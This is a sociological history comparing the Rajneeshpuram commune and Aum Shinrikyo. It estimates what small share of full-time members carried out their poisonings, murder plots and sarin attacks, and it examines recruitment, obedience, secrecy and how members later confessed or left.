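Rajneeshpuram, a commune in central Oregon, lasted less than five years, compared with almost sixty so far for the Sea Org. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh began building it in 1981, and it closed early in 1986 after its leaders' crimes came out, among them the largest bioterrorist attack in American history. Several of the people responsible later confessed or testified. Their accounts make it possible to estimate what share of the full-time members took part in the crimes, and they show how some came to agree to do so.

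Rajneesh, a former university professor, attracted Westerners to his ashram in Pune, India, in the 1970s. He offered meditation, group therapy and a good deal of sexual freedom. His followers called themselves sannyasins, a Hindu term for people who renounce worldly desires, but Rajneesh encouraged them to enjoy those desires.

### Followers, visitors and residents

It was easy to become a sannyasin. The New Republic's *Memoirs of an Ex-Sannyasin* is by a former disciple who joined by mail and still hadn't met Rajneesh almost two years later, when the commune invited her to spend a summer helping to build it. The Humanist's *Memoirs of a Spiritual Refugee* is a review by another former follower, who lived in her own apartment outside the Pune ashram. She found some of the therapy useful and remembers a fairly carefree time, but she left in 1979, after the mass deaths at Jonestown made her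 think the same thing could happen in Pune.

In an encyclopedia entry on the movement, Palmer estimates that it had around 20,000 core disciples at its peak. There is no comparable figure for people who read the books or took an occasional course.

Many followers knew the Oregon commune only from its summer festival, which drew as many as 10,000 to 15,000 people, according to *United States v. Croft* (Canby, 1997), an appeals court opinion on one of the murder plots. These lay followers paid for much of the full-time community through their vacations there. A week in a four-person tent cost $509, according to The Wire's *Rajneesh, the Guru Who Loved His Rolls Royces*. If 10,000 visitors paid that, one festival brought in about $5.1 million before costs, not much less than the $5.9 million the movement had paid for the ranch. Courses cost thousands of dollars more.

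In The Conversation's *I did research at Rajneeshpuram and here is what I learned*, the sociologist Marion Goldman gives a peak of about 2,000 residents. In Oregon Humanities' *Second-Chance Family*, she gives up to 2,500 long-term residents. Canby's figure of approximately 4,000 may include the roughly 1,500 homeless people the commune took in during 1984, since adding them to Goldman's higher figure gives the same total. The better estimate of the committed full-time membership is 2,000 to 2,500.

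Rajneesh spent most of the Oregon years in seclusion. He spoke directly only to a few of his personal staff and left his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, to run the commune. Residents called the department heads under her, most of them women, "moms." Sheela met Rajneesh privately every day and brought back his instructions, which hardly anyone else could check.

### Who lived at the ranch

*Who Lives in Utopia?* (Latkin, Hagan and colleagues, 1987) reports on a 1983 survey of residents by University of Oregon psychologists. *Rajneeshpuram Residents Profile*, by Roshani, a political scientist sympathetic to the commune, summarizes the main results. Residents were about 34 on average, and 54 percent were women. About 64 percent had a university degree, and 36 percent had a master's or doctorate.

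Three-quarters of the residents had been sannyasins for more than three years, so they had joined before the ranch existed. Nearly two-thirds had already lived at one of the movement's centers. The commune therefore selected strongly for people who had tried communal life and liked it, rather than drawing a cross-section of lay followers into full-time membership.

Residents also seemed happy. They averaged 15.2 on a scale of perceived stress, against 23.3 in a sample of the general population, and scored lower on depression and higher on self-esteem. Ninety-three percent placed themselves in the top two categories of life satisfaction. Their education probably explains some of the gap, and people who disliked the commune could have left before the survey. Residents may also have kept their doubts to themselves. The journalist Frances FitzGerald, in a book quoted in The Humanist, thought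 many of them had suspicions about the leaders that they hid from one another and even from themselves.

Goldman visited the commune ten times and talked with almost 100 residents. She was most interested in women in their thirties and forties who had given up successful careers and, occasionally, young children. They told her that professional success had left them anxious and lonely, and that they had felt forced to choose between work and marriage. Rajneesh told them they could have both. In *Passionate Journeys*, Goldman interprets their involvement as a search for love and acceptance.

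The commune usually gave these women jobs like their old ones. Lawyers worked in the legal department, and architects and city planners designed buildings and roads. One attorney told Goldman that "work is our meditation." Other residents spent twelve-hour days in the fields and greenhouses, and some were permanently injured on construction crews. Wealthy devotees lost hundreds of thousands of dollars they had invested.

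Still, most residents could expect to find work if they left, unlike someone who had joined the Sea Org at fourteen. An attorney who left Rajneeshpuram would mainly lose her friends, her home and the chance to live near Rajneesh.

A visitor with a master's degree in sociology, who came to the ranch in its last days, found a commitment so total that individual deviation was "unthinkable," according to Osho News' *Paradise lost as guru flees* (2018). But some people did deviate, including a man who checked on Rajneesh's seamstress, Veena. Sheela, who resented Veena, had sent her to live alone in a makeshift shelter and grow bean sprouts, and told the man not to talk to her because she was dangerous. After a few short conversations, he ignored the order completely and brought her snacks. Veena herself obeyed Sheela and stayed through one miserable job after another because she wanted to be near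 her guru and her friends.

### The poisoning

The commune needed permits from Wasco County, and two of the three county commissioners were hostile to it. Both were up for reelection in November 1984. Sheela's group decided to make large numbers of local voters too ill to vote, and to bring in new voters of its own.

On August 29, 1984, the two hostile commissioners visited the ranch, drank contaminated water there and fell ill. One needed hospital treatment. In the following weeks, members of the group contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county's largest town. The outbreak made 751 people ill and put 45 in the hospital, but nobody died. Goldman calls the poisonings a dress rehearsal for election day. The group gave up on the election in October and never carried out the main attack.

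Oxford University Press (2009) estimates that probably no more than a dozen leaders were fully aware of the poisonings or involved in them. Participants' later statements to investigators fit this estimate. At least eleven people seem to have helped plan the poisonings, and at least eight spread the bacteria at least once. Up to four helped prepare the bacteria, some perhaps without knowing what it was for.

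If only twelve people took part, these numbers imply that at least seven both helped plan the poisonings and carried them out. The commune's mayor, David Knapp, admitted contaminating food at one restaurant. He also said he had seen Sheela do the same in a supermarket, and had heard that Ma Anand Puja, the nurse who ran the commune's medical services, went to another restaurant in a wig.

The leaders at Rajneeshpuram planned the crime and did much of the work themselves instead of sending obedient followers to commit it. This meant that few people knew about it, and that the leaders did not have to find out how ordinary residents would react to such an order. Unlike in most groups, the people who carried out the crime were nearly the same people as the innermost circle of full-time members.

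The table compares several counts of Sheela's associates with the lowest and highest estimates of the number of residents.

| Group | People | Share of 2,000 residents | Share of 4,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved in the salmonella plot | About 12 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Indicted over murder plots | 7 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Left with Sheela in September 1985, including her | 16 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Accomplices in Rajneesh's accusations against Sheela | About 24 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

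The rows overlap, and leaving with Sheela did not make someone a criminal. Operatives were probably about 1 percent of residents or fewer. The dozen poisoners were 0.06 percent of Palmer's 20,000 core disciples.

These percentages don't measure how many people would have agreed if Sheela had asked them, because she approached people she already trusted. Hundreds of other residents might have agreed, or the thirteenth person she asked might have called the police.

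### Wiretaps and sham marriages

Zaitz's *25 years after Rajneeshee commune collapsed, truth spills out* describes the commune's wiretapping as the largest illegal operation of its kind ever uncovered. Much of it took place at Rajneeshpuram. It is unclear how many people installed the equipment or listened to the recordings. Prosecutors charged several members, including Phyllis Caldwell. Canby does not mention her holding any important position.

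The eavesdropping suggests that Sheela did not trust devotion to keep residents loyal. She would have had little reason to bug the commune if she had believed that deviation was unthinkable.

The immigration fraud needed more people than the poisoning, because every sham marriage took a foreigner and an American citizen. In the 1983 survey, 74 percent of residents were married but only 65 percent reported living with their spouses. If both figures describe all residents, the gap comes to about 180 people in a commune of 2,000. Some of them may have married for a visa, though couples can live apart for other reasons. Goldman found that sannyasins later dismissed such marriages as minor offenses that hurt nobody, which presumably made volunteers easier to find. Taking part in a sham marriage is poor evidence that someone would have been willing to poison strangers.

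Carrying a gun doesn't show much by itself either. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* reports that in early 1984 the commune gave semiautomatic weapons to its police and its private security force, and that Sheela threatened armed resistance to the enforcement of land-use and immigration laws. The guards' job was to patrol, and the threatened battle never happened.

### The murder plots

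By 1985 the commune was in serious legal trouble. Federal authorities were investigating the marriages, and a jury had awarded $1.7 million to a former member who sued to recover a loan. Sheela told several department heads that the commune could never get a fair trial in Oregon. At a later meeting, she said they would have to assassinate some of the commune's enemies, including Charles Turner, the U.S. Attorney for Oregon.

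Canby describes how the group prepared to kill Turner. Susan Hagan, who ran construction and security, told the others that they had to support Sheela, and said she would run the meeting herself "so that everyone knows that Sheela isn't forcing us to this." Sally-Anne Croft, the head of finance, was to provide money. Jane Stork and Caldwell traveled to Texas and New Mexico and bought handguns, and others watched Turner's movements. But nobody tried to kill him, and one of the plotters eventually threw the guns into a lake with the approval of others.

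In her speech, Hagan presented the plan as a free choice but made it clear that a loyal person would choose it. Anyone who stayed in the room after that accepted some responsibility and would have found it harder to say later that Sheela had made them do it.

An outside doctor persuaded Sheela that Devaraj, Rajneesh's personal physician, was incompetent and had caused Rajneesh's blood poisoning. According to The Humanist, she asked a group of twenty for a volunteer to "get rid of" Devaraj. Stork offered, and injected him with a drug that could have killed him. Devaraj spent weeks in the hospital but survived.

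Sheela needed only one volunteer from the twenty, and once someone offered, the others didn't have to decide. The low rate of volunteering among people so close to the leader therefore may not show how many would have agreed. It is more telling that there is no sign that any of the other nineteen warned Devaraj or the police. This suggests that many more people were willing to keep quiet about an attempted murder than were needed to commit it.

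### Why some people agreed and others avoided it

Stork's memoir gives the fullest account of how a lay follower became an operative. She was a schoolteacher in Western Australia, married to a geologist, with two children. In 1977 she looked for counseling about personal and marital problems. A friend had recommended a psychologist, who was on leave and taking calls at home, and that home was a Rajneesh meditation center. She joined by mail, spent a month in Pune, and then moved there with her family.

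In Oregon the commune assigned her to its legal department, where she worked close to Sheela. She volunteered to kill Turner as well as Devaraj. At the time her actions seemed right to her, and she believed she was acting out of love for Rajneesh. By the end she was exhausted and paranoid, and "did not recognize the person I had become."

Her account took shape long after the commune had collapsed and she had been to prison, and its title, *Breaking the Spell*, already contains an explanation. But the outline is believable because it doesn't depend on her memory of her feelings. Nobody had recruited her in 1977 with violence in mind. An office job brought her into Sheela's circle, and she went from a telephone call to an attempted murder over about eight years.

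Sheela also told people that Rajneesh approved. Knapp testified that she played doubters a tape of Rajneesh's muffled voice saying they should do whatever was necessary to preserve his vision. Sheela's husband at the time, John Shelfer, recalled in 2020 that she would ask Rajneesh a broad question and then treat his answer as permission for something specific. If so, some of her associates thought they were obeying Rajneesh, who may never have heard of the plan. Knapp also told investigators that, according to Sheela, Rajneesh had said not to worry if a few people died. This evidence is secondhand, and prosecutors never charged Rajneesh with the poisoning.

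The clearest case of obedience involves a laboratory technician whom Puja ordered to help prepare the salmonella. He objected that it was dangerous but eventually did as she said. He may not have known what Puja intended to do, in which case he was not an operative in the full sense. Knapp also objected to some proposals, but mostly because he feared investigators would trace them.

One of the first tasks given to Alma Peralta, Sheela's aide, was to drive alone to schools and nursing homes in The Dalles and contaminate the food. She told a grand jury in 1990 that, to her relief, the staff were watching her closely. She said she threw the material away in the street, then went back and reported that she had done the job. She had a motive to make herself look better, since she was hoping for lenient treatment, but her account is not flattering enough to be an obvious invention, and she also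 admitted trying to infect an elderly man at a political meeting. She later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder.

Peralta could lie because Sheela had no good way to check. When a planned poisoning made nobody ill, Sheela couldn't easily tell whether the operative had lost her nerve or the method had failed. Leaders who want to hide a crime from the police can't easily send a supervisor along, so a reluctant operative can pretend to have carried it out.

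### Homeless people as voters

In the fall of 1984, the commune sent buses to cities around the country and invited homeless people to live at the ranch. It called the program Share-a-Home. About 1,500 came, and Sheela hoped they would vote for the candidates she favored.

Voting, like the alleged party sign-ups in South Korea, requires little of people, but the plan still failed, first because of the registration rules. The county clerk required all new voters to prove they were eligible, and state officials watched registrations closely. People who had just arrived by bus could not easily show that they had settled in the county. When it became clear that most of them would not be able to vote, the commune boycotted the election.

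The scheme was also impossible to hide. Reporters guessed its purpose in September. Many residents of The Dalles already suspected the commune of causing the outbreak, and they turned out in large numbers to vote against it.

The commune was never likely to outvote the rest of Wasco County, which had about 20,000 people. Suppose 8,000 voters outside the commune would normally have taken part. Even if all 2,500 long-term residents and all 1,500 newcomers had voted together, Sheela would have needed to keep more than 4,000 of the others at home, over five times the number of people the poisoning made ill. Many commune residents also could not vote because they were not American citizens.

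More committed recruits would not have solved these problems, but the newcomers were too uncommitted to be of much other use. They had come for food and a bed, and they increased the number of people the commune had to support by more than half. Sheela could hardly trust them with secrets, since any of them could leave and tell a reporter. Almost all of them left within months.

Their stay also bears on Lofland and Stark's idea that intensive contact with committed members turns believers into deployable agents. The newcomers ate and slept among some of the most committed sannyasins, yet very few seem to have joined them. The stay was short, and the leaders lost interest once the newcomers could no longer provide votes, but living with believers evidently did little to convert people who did not already believe.

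### How the secret came out

The dozen or so people in the salmonella plot kept it secret for about a year. Health officials at first blamed the outbreak on restaurant workers who had not washed their hands. In February 1985 James Weaver, an Oregon congressman, accused the commune in a speech to the House of Representatives. His case was well reasoned but circumstantial, and according to the sociologist Lewis Carter, who wrote a book about Rajneeshpuram, many people treated his concern as paranoid.

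Devaraj then told Rajneesh about Sheela's spending and her treatment of other sannyasins, and Rajneesh confronted her. Sheela and 15 other leaders left the commune on September 14 and 15, 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Top Disciple Calls Guru a Liar*. Within days, Rajneesh held press conferences accusing them of attempted murder, arson, wiretapping and poisoning, and he invited the police to investigate. Sheela denied the accusations in an interview with a German magazine.

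About fifty investigators entered the ranch on October 2. They found bacteria in a clinic laboratory that matched the strain from the restaurants. Knapp, Ava Avalos and other insiders began to talk. Berman's defection constraint, the idea that one betrayal can ruin a secret operation, would lead us to expect an informer much earlier. The insiders seem instead to have responded to a shock that hit everyone at once. While Sheela was in charge, informing meant losing one's home and friends and perhaps becoming a target. After she fled, her remaining associates had no leader to protect, and each had a reason to reach the prosecutors before the others.

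| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ma Anand Sheela | Rajneesh's secretary | Sentences of up to 20 years, served together; released after 29 months |
| Ma Anand Puja | Head of medical services | Sentences of up to 15 years, served together; released after 29 months |
| Jane Stork | Legal department | Ten years for the attempt on Devaraj; served 20 months |
| Sally-Anne Croft | Second-in-command, head of finance | Five years for the Turner plot |
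| Susan Hagan | Head of construction and security | Five years for the Turner plot |
| Richard Langford | Weapons expert | Served three years |
| Alma Peralta | Sheela's aide | Served two years |
| David Knapp | Mayor | Two years for false statements |
| Phyllis Caldwell | Member | Five years' probation for wiretapping |
| Ava Avalos | Managed Rajneesh's correspondence | Complete immunity |

Sheela and Puja entered Alford pleas in 1986, which let them accept conviction without admitting guilt. Neither has given investigators an account of what she did. In a 2021 film, Sheela again denied carrying out the poisoning, according to Food Safety News' *Former guru follower decries bio-terror guilt in new Netflix documentary* (2021).

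The history of the plots relies heavily on accounts from people who received lighter sentences for giving them. Croft and Hagan denied taking part, and Stork told an interviewer that neither had been at the meeting where the Turner plot began. Three witnesses placed a man at a meeting on a date when he was abroad. The jury initially could not agree on one of the two defendants, but it eventually convicted both. These problems leave more doubt about who attended which meeting than about whether the plot existed, since the witnesses agreed on its outline and confessed to serious crimes of their own.

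Stork had moved to Germany, which refused to extradite her on charges over the plot against Turner. When her son in Australia fell terminally ill, the warrant kept her from visiting him, so she gave herself up. Judge Malcolm Marsh decided on mercy, and she went free. Her case was the last to close, in 2005, twenty years after the plot.

Rajneesh left Oregon by private plane in October 1985, and federal agents arrested him when it landed in North Carolina. He reached a plea agreement on immigration charges, received a suspended sentence and a $400,000 fine, and had to leave the country.

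### After the commune

The residents had to leave as well, because the ranch had no purpose without Rajneesh and was heavily in debt. Only a small crew stayed to close it down. No one could have lived there for more than about five years, however devoted, so length of residence is a poor measure of commitment.

The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Neighbors Still Haunted 10 Years After Fall of Commune* reports that some residents followed Rajneesh back to Pune, while others scattered around the world. He reopened the ashram, took the name Osho in 1989 and died the next year. Palmer reports that Rajneesh's followers gave up communes, red clothes and the necklace with his picture. They tended instead to live and work in cooperatives and to meditate and hold parties together. In 2014 more than 200 small meditation centers were still running, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's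 *Osho/Rajneesh Timeline*, and Pune still received visitors.

The movement outlived its main full-time community by decades, in a form that required much less commitment. Prosecutors can find little to shut down in a meditation center with a few regular visitors, and such a center can survive a scandal on another continent.

Former residents seem to have coped well. *Coping After the Fall* (Latkin, 1993) compared mailed questionnaires from 231 of them with those from 53 university alumni. The former residents varied in how involved they still were with the movement, but showed little depression or anxiety and few physical symptoms of distress. Latkin suggested that their beliefs and way of life had helped them cope. Their education is at least as good an explanation, since most of the accomplished women Goldman followed went back to their old professions or found new ones. The 231 were only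 about a tenth of the people who had lived at the ranch, and people in serious trouble are less likely to keep a current address on file or answer a survey.

It is harder to say how many kept their faith. Goldman writes in Oregon Humanities that most sannyasins still believe in their guru, but in a later article for The Conversation she writes that very few of those who answered her 1997 questionnaire still believed in him. The two statements may describe different people. The questionnaire went to women she had studied in Oregon, whether or not they had stayed in touch with the movement. The people she met at reunions or through friends, such as Veena, were likely to be the ones who still cared. Belief may also range from regarding Rajneesh as enlightened to being glad to have known him.

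Former residents also disagree about Rajneesh's guilt. Goldman found that most were certain he had not known about the poisoning. But in a survey published in *Sociology of Religion* in 1994, most sannyasins said they thought he had known about Sheela's illegal activities. Those activities included the sham marriages, which many sannyasins had never considered very wrong.

Former residents' friendships lasted better than their commitment to the doctrine. Goldman reports that most people who had spent at least two years at the commune still kept in touch, and some lived together or near one another. One woman left the movement a year after the collapse, disgusted by what she was learning about it. When Goldman wrote to her in 1997, she had "no regrets" and still remembered Oregon fondly.

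## Renunciates and lay members of Aum Shinrikyo

Members of the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo, unlike the poisoners in Oregon, killed people. They released sarin, a nerve agent they had made, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven, and on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killing thirteen and injuring thousands. Aum is one of the best cases for comparing full-time members with lay followers because it formally distinguished between them, the police found a list of the full-time members in 1995, and a government agency has monitored what is left of the movement since 2000.

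Aum Shinrikyo's founder, Shoko Asahara, was born Chizuo Matsumoto and grew up poor and partly blind. He worked in Tokyo as an acupuncturist and herbal remedy seller. In 1984 he started a yoga group there with about fifteen followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the group took its final name in 1987, and its first members renounced the world that year.

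### From yoga student to renunciate

Renunciates, or *shukkesha*, left their families, gave up their property and lived in Aum's communes and centers. Lay members, or *zaike*, kept their homes and jobs. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono 1995) reports that Aum gave ranks to lay members who had made progress in their practice, and held ceremonies for their weddings, children and ancestors. Lay members could therefore have a fairly complete religious life without renouncing anything.

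Many people first came across Asahara in print. Occult magazines reported that he could levitate, and his early books promised to teach psychic powers. A reader might take yoga lessons, join as a lay member and pay for initiations, in which Asahara or a senior disciple was supposed to pass on spiritual energy. The last step was to renounce the world, usually hoping to progress quickly toward *gedatsu*, or emancipation. Some people took these steps quickly. Fumihiro Joyu, later Aum's spokesman, joined in August 1986 at 24 and renounced the world the following May, according to Baffelli's *Hikari no Wa* (2012).

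Others renounced because they were frightened. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all of them lost badly. Two months later he warned that the end of the world was near and took about 1,300 members to a seminar on the remote island of Ishigaki. According to *Aum Shinrikyō and Its Use of the Media* (Watanabe, 2005), about 500 of them decided to renounce, which raised the number of renunciates to 800. More than half of Aum's full-time members had therefore decided at about the same time and under the same threat. It is unlikely that 500 people would have given up their homes that spring without the prophecy, although members willing to sail through a storm to hear about the apocalypse were already unusually committed.

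Former members told Watanabe's sources that there were two kinds of believer. Some wanted emancipation, devoted themselves to ascetic practice and paid little attention to the prophecies. Others were attached to Asahara himself and feared what was prophesied. If this is right, members did the same exhausting exercises for different reasons, and a renunciate's endurance was a poor guide to whether he would obey an order unrelated to his own enlightenment.

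A list that police found in 1995 had 1,114 renunciates on it, three-quarters of them in their twenties or thirties. Aum claimed about 10,000 followers in Japan, so roughly one in nine had renounced the world. That figure of 10,000 may include people who had bought a course and drifted away.

The Russian figures are much less certain. Aum began recruiting in Russia in 1992, partly through radio and television programs. Watanabe reports a figure of 30,000 Russian members by 1995, but his encyclopedia entry *Aum Shinrikyō* (Watanabe, 2005), published the same year as that report, gives more than 20,000. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency later counted about 140 in its *Outline of the Request to Renew the Surveillance Period*. Russia had banned Aum by then, which must have driven many members away or into hiding, but a fall of more than 99 percent also suggests that most of the original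 30,000 had done little more than sign up.

Full-time life lost some of its appeal even before the attacks. Shimazono found that in 1991 and 1992 lay membership was growing, but more renunciates were leaving the communes and too few volunteers were replacing them. He suspects that *gedatsu* was part of the problem. Renunciates had given up everything to reach it, but Aum kept adding further stages and never made clear how anyone would know they had reached it. Shimazono also suggests, in what he calls largely conjecture, that Asahara may have returned to prophecies of war partly to give the renunciates a purpose again, which fits the timing.

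### Rank and ascetic practice

Asahara decided how far each disciple had advanced. Promotion depended on devotion to him and willingness to undergo extreme practices, so a renunciate who questioned him risked losing her standing as well as his approval. Successful disciples received a "holy name." In June 1994 Aum declared its own government, with Asahara as "sacred ruler" and 22 ministries, each headed by a senior disciple.

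Some practices were designed to fill believers' minds with Asahara. In solitary confinement, a method he had picked up on a trip to India, they watched videos of his talks for several days without a break. In another exercise, they pictured his face while repeating, for sixteen to twenty hours a day, a vow that began "I pledge faithfulness to Aum, the Guru and the god Shiva." Some drank a brew made from his boiled hair. According to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *30 Years After the Subway Sarin Attack*, a single hair cost 1,000 yen, and a cup of his used bathwater cost 20,000 to 30,000 yen.

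Some of these practices trained renunciates in obedience, but people who meditate alone for days may also just want to meditate. Shimazono points out that the practices left renunciates with weak ties to one another. Many high-demand groups keep their members through friendship. In Aum, each person's main relationship was with the guru, and there were few independent groups of believers who might have discussed a strange instruction.

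The agency emphasizes a practice called Mahamudra, in which, it says, disciples gave up their own will and blindly carried out whatever Asahara told them to do, including killing. It says they committed the sarin attacks as an exercise in Mahamudra. Shimazono describes Mahamudra as a stage of attainment, which Asahara certified that his leading disciple, Hisako Ishii, had reached in May 1988. Both accounts could be right, since disciples might have shown that they had reached the stage by obeying painful orders.

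The agency also quotes a sermon from January 1987, in which Asahara spoke in the voice of an ideal disciple who thinks only of the guru and would die or even kill for him. Aum was then a yoga group with a few hundred members and had not hurt anyone. His listeners probably took the sermon as an exaggerated expression of devotion.

Violence inside the communes began in the fall of 1988, when Asahara started having reluctant disciples beaten. He was frustrated that his disciples were advancing too slowly to save the world. Aum taught that suffering removed bad karma, so it considered a beating from a superior an act of kindness.

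### Killing as a spiritual benefit

*Poa* comes from a Tibetan word for moving a dead person's consciousness to a higher realm. Asahara performed such rituals for members who had died and for their relatives. There was nothing sinister about these rituals, which had a similar purpose to the services other Japanese Buddhists hold for the dead.

In the fall of 1988, a member named Terayuki Majima died during ascetic practices that Asahara had ordered. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion at the time, and its leaders covered up the death. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped with the cover-up, lost his faith and decided to leave and tell the public what had happened. In February 1989, a group of disciples killed him on Asahara's orders.

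Asahara explained the killing by arguing, roughly, that anyone who damaged Aum's mission would create terrible karma and spend ages in hell. In his account, a guru who had reached final emancipation could foresee this and send the person's soul to a better rebirth. By having the person killed before the damage was done, the guru saved the victim from hell and protected the mission. By this reasoning the killing was an act of compassion, and Aum called it *poa* too.

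Taguchi was a danger to Aum's leaders for an ordinary reason, and they would have had a motive to silence him whatever their theology. The doctrine then made the next killings easier. It could also be applied to almost anyone, because Aum taught that everyone living in the ordinary world was collecting bad karma and heading for hell.

In November 1989 disciples murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers, a doctor named Tomomasa Nakagawa, later said he had felt elated when Asahara chose him for this "salvation mission," because it meant the guru had recognized how far he had advanced spiritually. Aum called such killings *poa* and taught that only a superior being could perform them.

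Nakagawa would never have killed the Sakamotos on his own initiative, but his statement suggests that by the time the order came, he felt no reluctance to carry it out. People accused of murder have reasons to say they were under someone else's control, and he may have forgotten or hidden some doubts. Still, it would be odd for a defendant to invent elation, since it hardly makes him more sympathetic.

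Rivalry had some of the same effect as orders. Senior disciples competed for Asahara's favor, and some of them suggested targets for *poa* themselves.

Lay members had much less opportunity to learn about this. The main text on the subject was a photocopied collection of 57 of Asahara's lectures, which Aum used to train senior disciples and never officially published in full. Shimazono, a leading specialist on Japanese religion who had read much of Aum's literature, could only write in 1995 that it "would not be surprising" if such a teaching had existed in secret.

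### Members who tried to leave

Taguchi was the first member whom Aum killed to stop him from leaving. The agency's *Aum Shinrikyo Special Feature* lists another killing of a member in January 1994. The victim, Kotaro Ochida, was a pharmacist who had already left. He and another former member, Hideaki Yasuda, returned to one of the communes to bring out Yasuda's sick mother. Renunciates caught both men, and Asahara told Yasuda that he could go home only if he killed his friend. Yasuda strangled Ochida while senior disciples stood around him. The order, Yasuda's reluctance and the killing are not in doubt. Yasuda killed because he expected to die otherwise, so his case is quite different from that of Nakagawa, who was willing.

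Aum locked up members who wanted to quit, sometimes for long periods in small cells, and called it ascetic practice. It also kidnapped people who had already left. Some of the captors believed they were rescuing their friends from hell. Shimazono knew of no such incidents before 1993, though he was writing only months after the police raids. In February 1995 members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister belonged to Aum, to try to get money, and he died soon afterward.

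In his encyclopedia entry, Watanabe reports that 33 members were missing. If all of them were renunciates, they would make up 3 percent of the 1995 list. Some may have died during practices, as Majima did, and others may have gone into hiding.

Many renunciates left Aum in 1991 and 1992, and most of them seem to have survived. The known victims had generally threatened to expose something or tried to take someone else with them. A renunciate who had seen nothing criminal probably had a good chance of getting out in those years, but a much worse one from 1994.

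### Who took part and who knew

Seven men went to Matsumoto for the 1994 attack. In the Tokyo subway attack, five men released the sarin and five others drove them to and from the stations. One man took part in both attacks, so sixteen people were at the scene of at least one, and all were renunciates.

In 2018 Japan executed Asahara and twelve disciples. According to the Religious Information Research Center's *Domestic Media Reactions to the Execution of Aum Death Row Inmates* (2018), each had been involved in the Sakamoto murders, the Matsumoto attack or the subway attack. Japanese courts convicted 190 people connected with Aum. They convict nearly everyone prosecutors indict, so the number indicted can't have been much higher.

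| Group | People | Share of 1,114 renunciates |
|---|---|---|
| At the scene in Matsumoto | 7 | 0.6% |
| Released sarin on the subway or drove those who did | 10 | 0.9% |
| Executed, including Asahara | 13 | 1.2% |
| Convicted of any crime connected with Aum | 190 | 17% |

The first two shares are close to the estimate of about 1 percent for Rajneeshpuram. Like that estimate, they don't measure how many members would have agreed to take part. Attacking five trains took ten people, and Asahara might well have found twenty if he had wanted to attack ten trains.

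The list of members executed doesn't closely match the list of those who took part in Aum's crimes. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who released sarin on one of the Tokyo subway trains, received a life sentence because he had confessed and helped the police. Hideo Murai, who was central to the weapons program, never stood trial because a man stabbed him to death a month after the attack.

The last row differs most from Rajneeshpuram. Making weapons on the scale Asahara wanted took buildings, money and workers, so it involved far more people than an attack did. But 17 percent is an upper limit on the share of renunciates who committed crimes, since some of the 190 may have been lay members. Not all of the 190 were operatives, since the charges included lesser offenses, and some people who did part of the work may not have known what it was for.

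Aum chose its operatives partly for their skills. Several had been doctors or scientists before they became renunciates, including Masami Tsuchiya and Seiichi Endo, who made the sarin. Despite the operatives' training and devotion, several attempts to use biological weapons on the public between 1990 and 1993 failed.

Rank was a less reliable guide to who took part in the violence. Five people held the highest rank below Asahara: Murai, Ishii, Joyu, Asahara's wife, and his third daughter, who was eleven at the time of the subway attack. Joyu had run Aum's Russian branches since 1992 and lived mostly outside Japan. He denied Aum's guilt on television every day that spring and later went to prison for perjury, but investigators never linked him directly to the violence.

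Many senior members seem not to have known how large the weapons program was, because people in each part of the organization knew little about the other parts. But from 1993 Asahara talked about sarin in his sermons, and members sang songs in praise of it. In 1994 he told them that enemies were spraying it on their commune, so a renunciate who heard rumors about poison gas already had an explanation in which Aum was the victim.

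Outsiders who visited Aum's buildings also failed to find out what it was doing. In February 1995 Hiromi Shimada, a professor of religion, toured the building suspected of being a sarin factory. He reported that it was a religious facility and that Aum had become "an ordinary religious organization." After the subway attack, Aum invited a group of American scholars that included J. Gordon Melton, who later gave the milder account of Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force. They spent a few days in Aum's buildings and publicly supported its claim to be innocent. Their visit shows how little people may learn on a tour that the group has arranged, though it doesn't prove that Melton was wrong about Scientology.

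The Sakamoto murders stayed secret for almost six years. The small number of people involved probably made the secret easier to keep. As in Oregon, the confessions came after a shock that affected the whole group at once. Two days after the subway attack, several thousand police officers began raiding Aum's buildings. They arrested hundreds of members over the next few months, including Asahara in May. Hayashi and others then began to confess.

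### Who left after the arrests

Between 80 and 90 percent of Aum's members left. According to Baffelli, lay members left first. Many renunciates had no job or savings to go back to and had cut off their families. Former members told Baffelli that some of them had expected to lose more by leaving than by staying.

The table puts together counts of renunciates and lay members from Shimazono, Baffelli, Watanabe and the agency's *The Danger of Aum Shinrikyo* (2025).

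| Date | Renunciates | Lay members | Renunciates as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1995 | 1,114 | About 8,900 | 11% |
| April 1998 | About 500 | About 600 | 45% |
| March 2000 | 567 | 589 | 49% |
| February 2025 | About 250 | About 1,350 | 16% |

After three years, the number of renunciates had fallen to 45 percent of its original level, and the number of lay members to 7 percent. If few people moved between the two groups, renunciates were between six and seven times as likely as lay members to stay. Aum's original lay total of 8,900 was probably inflated, but even if only half of those people had been members, renunciates would still have been more than three times as likely to stay.

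The difficulty of leaving can explain much of this, and so can selection, because people who had given up everything for Asahara were presumably more devoted from the start. Renunciates also lived with other believers, who could offer them explanations, at first simple denials. As the evidence mounted, some members decided that the crimes had been a conspiracy against Asahara. Others accepted that Aum had committed the crimes and used its doctrine to justify them.

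Renunciates who did not leave in the first few years after 1995 tended to stay for a very long time. The number of renunciates fell by about 23 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, but by only about 3 percent a year between 2000 and 2025, after allowing for anyone who joined. This slowdown would be expected if those most likely to leave had done so early.

Few newcomers seem to have replaced them. In its report on 2021, *Aum Shinrikyo*, the agency found that most live-in members of the main successor groups, and all of those in Joyu's group, had joined before the subway attack. Its latest annual report, *Review and Prospects of Internal and External Situations*, again says that many of the renunciates joined before the attacks. If at least half of the 250 renunciates counted in 2025 did so, 125 to 250 people have belonged to the movement for thirty years or more. This is up to 22 percent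 of the number of renunciates in 1995, though some of these long-standing members may have been lay members then.

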